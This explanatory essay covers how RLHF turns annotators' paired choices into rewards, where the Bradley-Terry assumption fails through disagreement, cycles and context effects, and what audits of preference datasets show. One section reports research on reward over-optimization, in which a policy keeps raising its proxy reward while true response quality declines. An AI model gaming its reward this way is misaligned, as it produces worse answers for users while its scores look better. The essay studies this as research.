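# Disagreeing and inconsistent annotators as a cause of preference over-fitting

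## How paired comparisons become a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular tendency to answer questions well, so developers train it further, partly on human preferences. People called annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers adjust the model until it tends to write the kind of response that annotators pick. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

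The standard method assumes that each response has one score and that every choice is a noisy comparison of those scores. But annotators disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves. What the model learns from these disagreements depends on how the method turns choices into scores.

### Three steps, and a shortcut

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, which starts from a model already trained on good example answers.

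First, the model writes two responses to a prompt and an annotator says which is better. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says comparisons are popular partly because it is much easier to judge an answer than to write one. Many requests also have no correct answer, such as his example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Some forms also ask how much better the response is. Early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But Lambert reports that almost everyone then reduces the answer to one chosen response and one rejected response, so "slightly better" and "far better" end up as the same record. This record is called a hard label, while a soft label would keep the share of annotators who chose each response.

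The second step is to fit a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and 88% if it is 2 higher. The log-odds of choosing A equal A's score minus B's. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every response's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

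Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss is

−log P(chosen beats rejected)

and the developers minimize its average. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator went the other way, it is 2.13. Now suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B. The average loss is lowest when A leads by log(70/30), or about 0.85, because that is the lead at which the formula gives 70%.

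The third step is to train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses with high reward. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's, and a larger β penalizes that movement more. The objective includes the penalty because the reward model was trained only on responses like the starting model's, and its scores are less reliable on other responses.

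Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the third step: the best possible policy π multiplies the starting policy's probability π₀ of each response y by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But Z is the same for both responses to a prompt and Bradley-Terry only uses the difference between scores, so Z cancels. What remains is a loss written purely in terms of the policy:

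−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Developers can train the policy on this directly. DPO removes a training stage, but it still assumes Bradley-Terry, so any trouble with that assumption carries over.

### Where the formula comes from

Bradley-Terry, which turns a number into a probability, follows from an account of how people choose. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use this account to introduce it in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. When choosing, the annotator gets a utility from each response, equal to its score plus random noise, and picks the response with the higher utility. Models of this type are called random-utility models. The noise stands for everything the researcher doesn't observe, such as the annotator's mood or attention, or a phrase that happened to annoy them.

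The formula for the probability that A wins depends on the noise distribution. Suppose each response's noise is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Let d = r(A) − r(B). If A's noise is z, then A wins whenever B's noise is below z + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(z+d))). The overall probability that A wins is the average of this over z, weighted by the Gumbel density e^(−z) exp(−e^(−z)). Substituting t = e^(−z) turns that average into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the Bradley-Terry formula.

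Thurstone, a psychologist, had the same basic idea in 1927 with normal noise. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that a specimen of handwriting, say, strikes an observer as a bit better or worse each time, and that these impressions follow a normal curve around a typical value. He set out five cases. The simplest, Case V, assumes that every item has the same spread s and that the two impressions are independent (his more general cases allow unequal variances and correlations). The difference between two such impressions has variance 2s², so

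P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 75% of judgments favor A, then A sits about 0.95 of a standard deviation above B.

The choice between Gumbel and normal noise matters little for paired comparisons. If both models give the higher-scored response a 75% chance of winning, tripling the score gap raises that chance to 96.4% under Bradley-Terry and 97.8% under Case V. The two differ mainly in how often a much worse response wins, and it would take many lopsided comparisons to tell them apart. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, call it folklore that such models predict pairs about equally well, although they show that the noise can matter a great deal for how precisely one can estimate scores from larger sets. Swapping Bradley-Terry for Case V is therefore unlikely to fix the problems that disagreement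 causes.

Thurstone's law was originally about one observer who judges the same pair many times. To apply it to many people who each judge a pair once, he had to assume that their impressions also form a normal curve. He thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". His concern applies to preference data, which usually comes from many annotators who each make few judgments.

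### Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Preferring C to A instead would be intransitive. Real choices vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers often use a looser condition on choice probabilities called weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

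Bradley-Terry and Case V both guarantee weak stochastic transitivity, since the item with the higher score always wins more often than not. They also determine how often A must beat C, given how often A beats B and B beats C. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, the odds are 2 to 1 in each case, so A must beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Case V gives 81%. Data can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and still be far from these win rates.

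Bradley-Terry extends to choices among three or more responses, where each response wins with probability proportional to exp(r). The extension also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the relative odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. According to Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), Luce derived the formula from this assumption in 1959, Marley derived it from Gumbel-type noise, and McFadden proved in 1974 that the formula requires such noise.

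In the standard counterexample, which Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* describes, a traveler chooses between a car and a bus that take equally long, so each has a probability of one half. If the bus is replaced by a red bus and a blue bus, the formula gives each of the three options a third, so the car loses travelers even though the two buses differ only in color. A more plausible answer is that the car keeps its half and the buses share the rest. Two nearly identical responses to a prompt would cause the same problem. Training data made up only of pairs can't reveal it, because annotators never see a third option.

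### Three reasonable groups and no possible score

It is tempting to think that cycles only come from confused annotators. Condorcet's paradox, named after the 18th-century French mathematician, shows otherwise. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply it to language models. Split the annotators into three equal groups, each with a perfectly consistent ranking:

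| Question | Group ranking A-B-C | Group ranking B-C-A | Group ranking C-A-B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | B | A | A wins, 2/3 |
| B or C? | B | B | C | B wins, 2/3 |
| C or A? | A | C | C | C wins, 2/3 |

Each annotator's preferences are transitive, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is called a majority cycle. Scores that matched it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A bigger network or a different noise curve doesn't help, because the contradiction depends only on the order of the scores. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, if there are no ties, scores that agree with every majority exist if and only if there is no majority cycle.

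If each pair in this data comes up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, while predicting the true two-thirds would give 0.637. If the developers collect only A against B and B against C, the model fits both pairs perfectly but is worse overall, because it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time when C actually wins two-thirds of the time.

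It is harder to say how often such cycles occur. In simulations with three responses, Liu and colleagues find that about 6% of all possible mixtures of rankings produce one. They also prove that, under certain models of random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a single cycle is enough to count, even among nearly tied responses, and real annotators may agree more than random rankings do. The theorem shows that a single score will be wrong somewhere, but not how much harm the error does.

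The example doesn't refute random utility in general, either. Picking one of the three groups at random and using its ranking is a random-utility model, and it reproduces the table exactly. The example contradicts the narrower assumption that each response has one score with the same noise around it. Mixed logit drops this assumption by letting the scores vary between people.

### Three faults that get called over-fitting

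People often say that a preference-trained model "over-fit" when it goes wrong. The term can mean at least three different things, which need different fixes.

Preference over-fitting, in the strict sense, means learning accidental features of the particular labels, annotators or comparisons that the developers collected. For example, one annotator may have clicked the wrong button, or the few people who judged the poems may all have liked rhymes. The sign is that the reward model predicts its training comparisons much better than held-out ones, and more data of the right kind shrinks the gap. But this test won't reveal a quirk that both sets share, such as a taste for rhymes when the same people labeled both.

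A misspecified model has the wrong form, and the sign is error that more data doesn't remove. In the Condorcet example, there may be no gap between training and held-out error. Both are 0.693, and a million more comparisons wouldn't change that. Misspecification is hard to spot in practice because annotators' choices are partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some error. Developers need several judgments of the same pair to know how much error is unavoidable.

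Over-optimization happens a step later, when the policy trains against the reward. The sign is reward that keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large "gold" reward model play the annotators. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models trained on 90% of them, and the researchers then optimized against the small models and checked the gold score. One method they used was best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

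d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty's β). The score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The gold model always chose the response that it scored higher, so these labels had no noise and no disagreement in them. Over-optimization therefore doesn't need inconsistent annotators.

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also describes DPO-type methods. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

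The three faults can contribute to one another. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) argues that a reward model which over-fits limited data can lead directly to over-optimization. This can happen because a policy doesn't sample the reward model's errors evenly. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons and still be badly wrong on the responses that optimization favors. Not every error leads to over-optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere, which ranks responses perfectly and does no harm. Gao and colleagues show that if the error is just independent normal noise, true quality keeps rising with the reward, only more slowly, so an actual decline must have some other cause.

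Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested noisy labels directly in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They then added random errors of the kind Bradley-Terry assumes, which flipped about a third of the labels, and the same growth pattern held with a slightly looser fit. This is decent evidence that a reward model can tolerate a lot of random inconsistency. But every label still came from one underlying score, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when annotators want different things.

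## Laboratory experiments on cycles and context effects in human choice

Long before anyone trained a language model, psychologists tested whether people choose by giving each option a single score. They mostly used gambles, applicants and consumer products. Some experiments tested for cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Others tested for context effects, in which the choice between two options changes because of other options or the way the question is presented. Famous early experiments reported both effects, and later researchers challenged both findings.

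### Comparing one attribute at a time

Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, she picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise she picks the one with more experience. Applicant A has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, B has 122 and four years, and C has 124 and two years. She picks A over B and B over C on experience, but C over A on IQ. This sensible rule produces a cycle because it uses different attributes for different pairs.

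Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used this kind of rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, to design gambles that might produce cycles. The five gambles ran in even steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each card printed the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighboring gambles looked almost the same, so Tversky expected some people to choose between neighboring gambles by prize and between distant ones by chance of winning.

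Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who already tended toward this pattern. They judged every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. One student preferred the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighboring gambles, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 gamble 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. Another student described using almost exactly the predicted rule, but when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

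The cycles depended on how far apart the gambles were in probability and prize money. Tversky gave 36 other students a single session, and 13 of them met his screening criterion with the original gambles. Only six met it when he doubled the gaps in probability, and eight when he shrank the gaps in prize money.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept 15 of 36 students and built profiles around each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of their triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would expect from noisy but transitive choosers. But the instructions told students that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to giving them the rule.

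Cycles can also arise when people consider every attribute. Suppose response X scores 0 for accuracy and 2 for style, Y scores 1 and 1, and Z scores 2 and 0. An annotator multiplies any gap in style by 1.5 but squares any gap in accuracy, because large errors bother them disproportionately. X beats Y by 1.5 to 1, and Y beats Z by the same margin, but Z beats X by 4 to 3. Tversky proved that when people add up weighted differences like this across three or more attributes, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every weighting is linear. The method is then equivalent to giving each option a total score.

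Tversky explicitly set out to learn whether he could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions. His experiments provide little evidence of how common cycles are, because he hand-picked the students and designed the gambles for the purpose.

### One person with several rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even Tversky's selected students may never have had a cyclic preference. They imagine a student who keeps offering his advisor a choice of two meeting places. For each pair, she has a place she picks two-thirds of the time: the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the closer place. Her ranking on each day is transitive, but her choices across the three days form a cycle, as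 the groups' combined votes do in Condorcet's paradox.

So a violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that anyone's preferences are cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues instead test whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. Take one ranking of A, B and C and count how many of these statements are true: A is above B, B is above C, C is above A. All three can't be true, since that would be a cycle, so the count is at most 2. The probability of choosing A over B is the share of the time that the person holds a ranking with A above B, and likewise for the other pairs. Averaging the count over all the rankings the person might hold therefore gives

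P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The advisor's choices add up to exactly 2, so they satisfy the bound. The bound also holds for a group of people with different rankings and for every random-utility model, because each draw of utilities ranks the options.

Passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but the three probabilities sum to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can explain those choices. With up to five options, checking every triple in both directions fully tests the mixture model, but larger sets need further conditions.

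Six of Tversky's eight students had choice proportions that exceeded the bound on at least one triple. But with only 20 judgments per pair, small violations can occur by chance. The student described above reached 2.15 on one triple, yet the overall test for that student gave a p-value of 0.34. Only one of the eight students violated the bounds significantly, although another was borderline at 0.05. Regenwetter and colleagues also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, who corrected Tversky's significance test and found that only one of his violations remained significant.

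They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. They used three sets of gambles: Tversky's gambles adjusted to 2007 prices, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Seventeen students passed in all three sets, and the other failed in both cash sets. The team also reanalyzed 107 data sets that pooled choices across people and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

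This is strong evidence that Tversky's results don't require cyclic preferences, but passing the test doesn't prove that someone is transitive. Someone whose preferences are always cyclic could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 60% of the time, and the reverse 40% of the time. Each of the first three choices then has a probability of 0.6, and their sum of 1.8 passes easily. The test can also miss smaller violations. In simulations it caught 77% of alternatives drawn at random from outside the permitted region, but that average is weak evidence of how often it catches alternatives just outside it. Other evidence does point towards transitivity, though. Birnbaum (2010) used different tests and found that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder.

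A single reward score fails in either case, but the right replacement depends on the cause. A mixture of scores could be enough if people switch between transitive rankings. If individual preferences really are cyclic, no mixture of scores describes them correctly, even when it matches the choice probabilities.

### Adding a third option

Huber, Payne and Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. It occurs when people choose between two options that are each better in some way, and a decoy is added that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other. Hardly anyone picks the decoy, but more people pick the option it resembles, which researchers call the target.

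Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found a clear context effect in choices between gambles. When people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, 14% took the $516 gamble. When the researchers added a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the $516 gamble in both probability and payoff, the share choosing the $516 gamble doubled to 28%.

No random-utility model with stable utilities allows the attraction effect, in which adding a third option raises the target's share. If the target is chosen from three options, it has the highest utility of the three, so it would also have been chosen over its competitor in a pair. Adding an option can therefore lower the target's share or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, a property called regularity. Regularity also holds for a mixture of people with different tastes, so mixed logit can't produce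 a true attraction effect.

Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989, in which an option becomes more attractive when a third option makes it the middle choice. For example, a medium-length answer might do better against a short one when a very long one is also available.

In 1992 Simonson and Tversky proposed that people judge a trade-off by comparing it with other trade-offs they can see. Frederick and colleagues illustrate this with three cars, which get 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Going from the first car to the second costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, while going from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the third car makes the second look like a bargain. Simonson and Tversky argued that the same thing can happen across separate choices, an effect they called background contrast. Someone who has just seen an extra mile per gallon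 offered for $7,000 may be more willing to pay $1,000 for one in the next pair, even though the third car is no longer an option.

Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, also found that an earlier set of options can affect a later choice. People who had picked a target when its decoy was present were later less likely to choose a compromise option than people who had picked the equivalent option from a pair. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the groups were defined by people's earlier choices, and the decoy may have changed who made those choices.

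### The failed replications

In 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found that the attraction effect largely disappeared when people weren't comparing numbers. They had people taste drinks, eat jelly beans and look at photographs of hotel rooms. In one study, adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal cherry and normal grape reduced grape's share from 53% to 39%. This drop is the opposite of an attraction effect, although it was only marginally significant.

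They also presented gambles in two formats. With printed probabilities, a decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 21% to 37%. When a shaded wheel showed the same probabilities, the share barely moved, from 34% to 35%. Tversky had used similar wheels to encourage cycles, so the same kind of display may encourage cycles and suppress decoy effects, even though both are departures from a single score.

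Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests that used only numbers, two of five that added pictures or words to the numbers, and none of 27 in which people could experience or perceive at least one attribute directly. Several of those 27 were attempts to replicate published results. Simonson and Tversky had reported that adding an inferior pen raised the share of people who gave up $6 for a better pen from 36% to 46%. Frederick and colleagues found slight decreases when they tested this with 518 picnickers in Boston.

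Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect across 23 types of product and got 11 reliable effects, fewer than they would expect given their studies' statistical power. Verbal descriptions and pictures both made the effect substantially smaller.

Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that these failures weren't surprising. A decoy can't make the target more attractive if people don't notice that the decoy is worse, or if they care much more about something else, such as flavor. He also argued that well-designed studies often find the effect, particularly when price is one of the attributes. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) make the related point that researchers had studied the effect only in people who were nearly indifferent between the two main options.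 I think both sides can be right, because the effect exists but needs a noticeably worse decoy and a close choice, and many real choices have neither.

A newer result fits this reading. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) mainly tested whether language models could imitate particular people, but they also collected choices from the people themselves. They gave 501 participants written descriptions of the price and quality of printers, TVs and phone plans. The participants showed a significant attraction effect (p = 0.01) but no overall compromise effect (p = 0.38). The compromise effect appeared only among those who took longer to choose. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs replication.

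### Reversals that nobody made

Most of these experiments compare one group that saw two options with another that saw three. Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch warned in 2000 that pooled results of this kind can show a pattern that holds for no individual, even when the researchers assign people to groups at random.

Suppose 45 people out of 100 prefer A to B and 55 prefer B to A. Now add C, which is similar to B, and suppose that 20 of the people who prefer B to A like C even more. The count becomes 45 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C. A now beats B, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, because the people who switched to C weren't a random sample of the 100 but all came from the group that preferred B.

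The measured effect of a decoy can depend on whether researchers count the people who chose it. In a 1998 study of restaurants that Frederick and colleagues describe, Sen reported that a decoy raised the target's share from 38% to 61%. But Sen had dropped the 18 people who chose the decoy, leaving 28. 61% of 28 is about 17 people, or 37% of the original 46, so the target's share of the whole group hadn't risen. The reported increase could reflect a real context effect, or a difference in taste between the people who chose the decoy and everyone else. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with 199 people, the target's share was 47% without the decoy and 49% with it.

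A rise in the target's share of all participants' choices is much harder to explain away. If participants are randomly assigned to see the decoy, and the rise is too large to be sampling error, then some people must have switched to the target because of the decoy. Castillo notes that earlier studies used the name "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which violates regularity.

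### Which effects can reach preference data

The attraction and compromise effects require at least three options. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy as one extra option that raises another's utility, while a compromise needs two other options acting together. Annotators often see just two responses at a time, so neither effect can occur within a single comparison, but their choices can still form cycles across comparisons or be influenced by earlier pairs.

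| Effect | Responses on screen | Could differences in taste alone produce it in pooled data? |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle across three pairs | Two | Yes, up to the bound of 2 |
| Background contrast | Two, after earlier pairs | No, if chance decides who sees which earlier pairs |
| Attraction or compromise, as a higher share of all choices | Three or more | No, if chance decides who sees the extra option |
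| Attraction or compromise, as a gain relative to one competitor | Three or more | Yes |

Annotators may have seen more than two responses at once even if the final data contains only pairs. If they rank four responses on one screen and the developers split the ranking into six pairs, the other two responses may have influenced each recorded preference. The pairs from that screen will also never contain a cycle, because they all come from one ranking. When annotators see only two responses, the order of the responses and the wording of the question can still affect their choices.

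It is unclear how much of the laboratory evidence applies to text. Text responses have few numerical attributes, and the failed replications suggest that decoys are weak in those conditions. But a model's responses to the same prompt can be nearly identical apart from one obvious mistake, which would make it easy to see that one is worse. If Crosetto and Gaudeul's point carries over, context should matter most when two responses are about equally good, which is also when a small influence is most likely to change the label.

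Cycles seem at least as plausible for text as for gambles. Guidelines that tell annotators to put accuracy first and use style to separate responses of similar accuracy closely resemble the employer's rule. Tversky also suggested that people are more likely to score each option separately when they see the options one at a time, and to compare differences when they see the attributes one at a time. He didn't test this, but if he was right, asking for a side-by-side verdict on each criterion could encourage cycles that separate ratings would avoid.

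These experiments would also be hard to repeat with text. Tversky and Regenwetter's team could ask one person about the same pair 20 times because gambles are quick to judge and easy to confuse. An annotator would probably recognize a long essay the second time and might repeat the earlier answer from memory, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

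## Audits of annotators' disagreement and inconsistency

The laboratory experiments do not show how often annotators disagree about a language model's responses or contradict themselves. Most preference data does not show this either, because it contains only one label per comparison. Measuring disagreement requires several people to judge the same pair, and measuring inconsistency requires one person to judge the same thing twice. A few public datasets include pairs judged by several people, and two include a small number of repeat judgments by the same person.

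### Five datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, audited two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, with four judgments each. Its 189 annotators picked a winner or declared a tie, and said whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five judgments each from roughly 1,000 annotators in the US. These annotators read both responses but scored each one's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5, so researchers have to infer a preference from the difference in scores.

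Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected direct comparisons of about 40,000 pairs, again with three to five judgments of each. More than 6,400 annotators took part, including software engineers for coding questions and people with relevant degrees for scientific ones.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let 1,500 participants from around the world write their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects. Each participant saw up to four responses from different models and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The model with the highest rating then continued the conversation, with two responses per turn. Each prompt therefore has only one annotator, but PRISM still gives some idea of how far tastes differ. Among US participants, even the most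 popular model would win only 45% of the time against three others picked at random.

Community Alignment, the largest of the five, contains 233,319 comparisons (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four responses, and at least ten people did so for each of 2,582 prompts.

| Dataset | Annotators | Responses on screen | People per prompt | Judgment |
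|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189 | 2 | 4 | Winner or tie, with strength |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | 2 | 3 to 5 | Separate scores, 1 to 5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | 2 | 3 to 5 | Winner, with strength |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Up to 4, then 2 | 1 | Separate ratings, 1 to 100 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 4 | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts | Best of four |

The amount of disagreement in a dataset depends on the responses as well as the people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss, where some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. Annotators can't reveal this difference if every response they see is secular. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the ordinary way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Asking for four responses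 that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. The Community Alignment dataset used this method for three of the four responses to each opening prompt, so it probably contains more disagreement than ordinary samples would produce, and ordinary datasets may understate how much people disagree.

### Agreement after filtering

HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weighted version penalizes large disagreements more. The unfiltered labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have kappas of 0.27 and 0.39.

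Some of this gap probably comes from how Wang and colleagues cleaned their data before calculating kappa. For each pair, they kept the three judgments that agreed most with each other, and they dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

Suppose five annotators judge a pair on the dataset's scale, where −3 means the first response is much better and 3 means the second is. They answer −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest judgments are 1, 2 and 2, and their average rounds to 2, so the final label favors the second response and leaves out the two annotators who strongly preferred the first. With five annotators, at least three must favor the same response, so a pair can pass this filter however evenly people split.

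The kappas aren't exactly comparable, because the datasets have different annotators, scales and prompts, and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control. But a kappa of 0.89 among the judgments that agreed most is weak evidence of how much the whole group agreed.

Other researchers also filter out comparisons on which annotators disagree. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so the audit had to use the individual labels behind it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured AI judges' accuracy on the MT-Bench benchmark using only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous.

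### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of their preferences were slight or tied. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

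Simple mistakes could explain these rates. If each of four annotators independently had a 10% chance of picking the wrong response, 34% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. Evidence of real differences in taste therefore has to come from the content of the pairs they disagreed on.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories and four classes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

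| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
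| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Many of these disagreements are easy to understand. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, a request that can reasonably be read in two ways. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

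Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' errors. The examples support this, but the percentages are less certain because the three researchers were inferring other people's reasons and agreed only moderately about the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They also coded only pairs that annotators disagreed on. Responses often differ in length when annotators agree too, so it would help to know how often the same features appear in pairs without disagreement.

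Annotators may also mean different things by the same word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could apply their own meaning consistently. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement, but they would not remove differences in taste.

### Reward models on contested pairs

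If annotators split evenly over two responses, a Bradley-Terry reward model should ideally give both about the same score. *Diverging Preferences* tests this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, using reward models built on Llama 3 8B. It tests one version trained on majority votes and another trained on every annotator's label.

Using every label made the models less confident on agreed pairs as well as contested ones. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability that the higher-scored response would win fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%. Score gaps on contested pairs were still similar to those on agreed pairs.

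The researchers also measured whether a small score gap identifies a contested pair. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair on which annotators strongly split has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
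| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | Not tested |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | Not tested |

All of these are slightly worse than guessing. With every MultiPref label, the contested pair had the larger gap about 56% of the time. The models could predict preferences to some extent, with the two Bradley-Terry versions matching individual annotators' choices about 65% to 68% of the time, but they were not useful for detecting disagreement.

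One possible reason is that contested pairs often differ in an obvious way, such as length. If longer responses usually win, a reward model may give the longer one a much higher score even when people disagree about that pair. The disagreement is at least partly predictable from the text, because models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of rewards scored between 0.55 and 0.65 on the same test.

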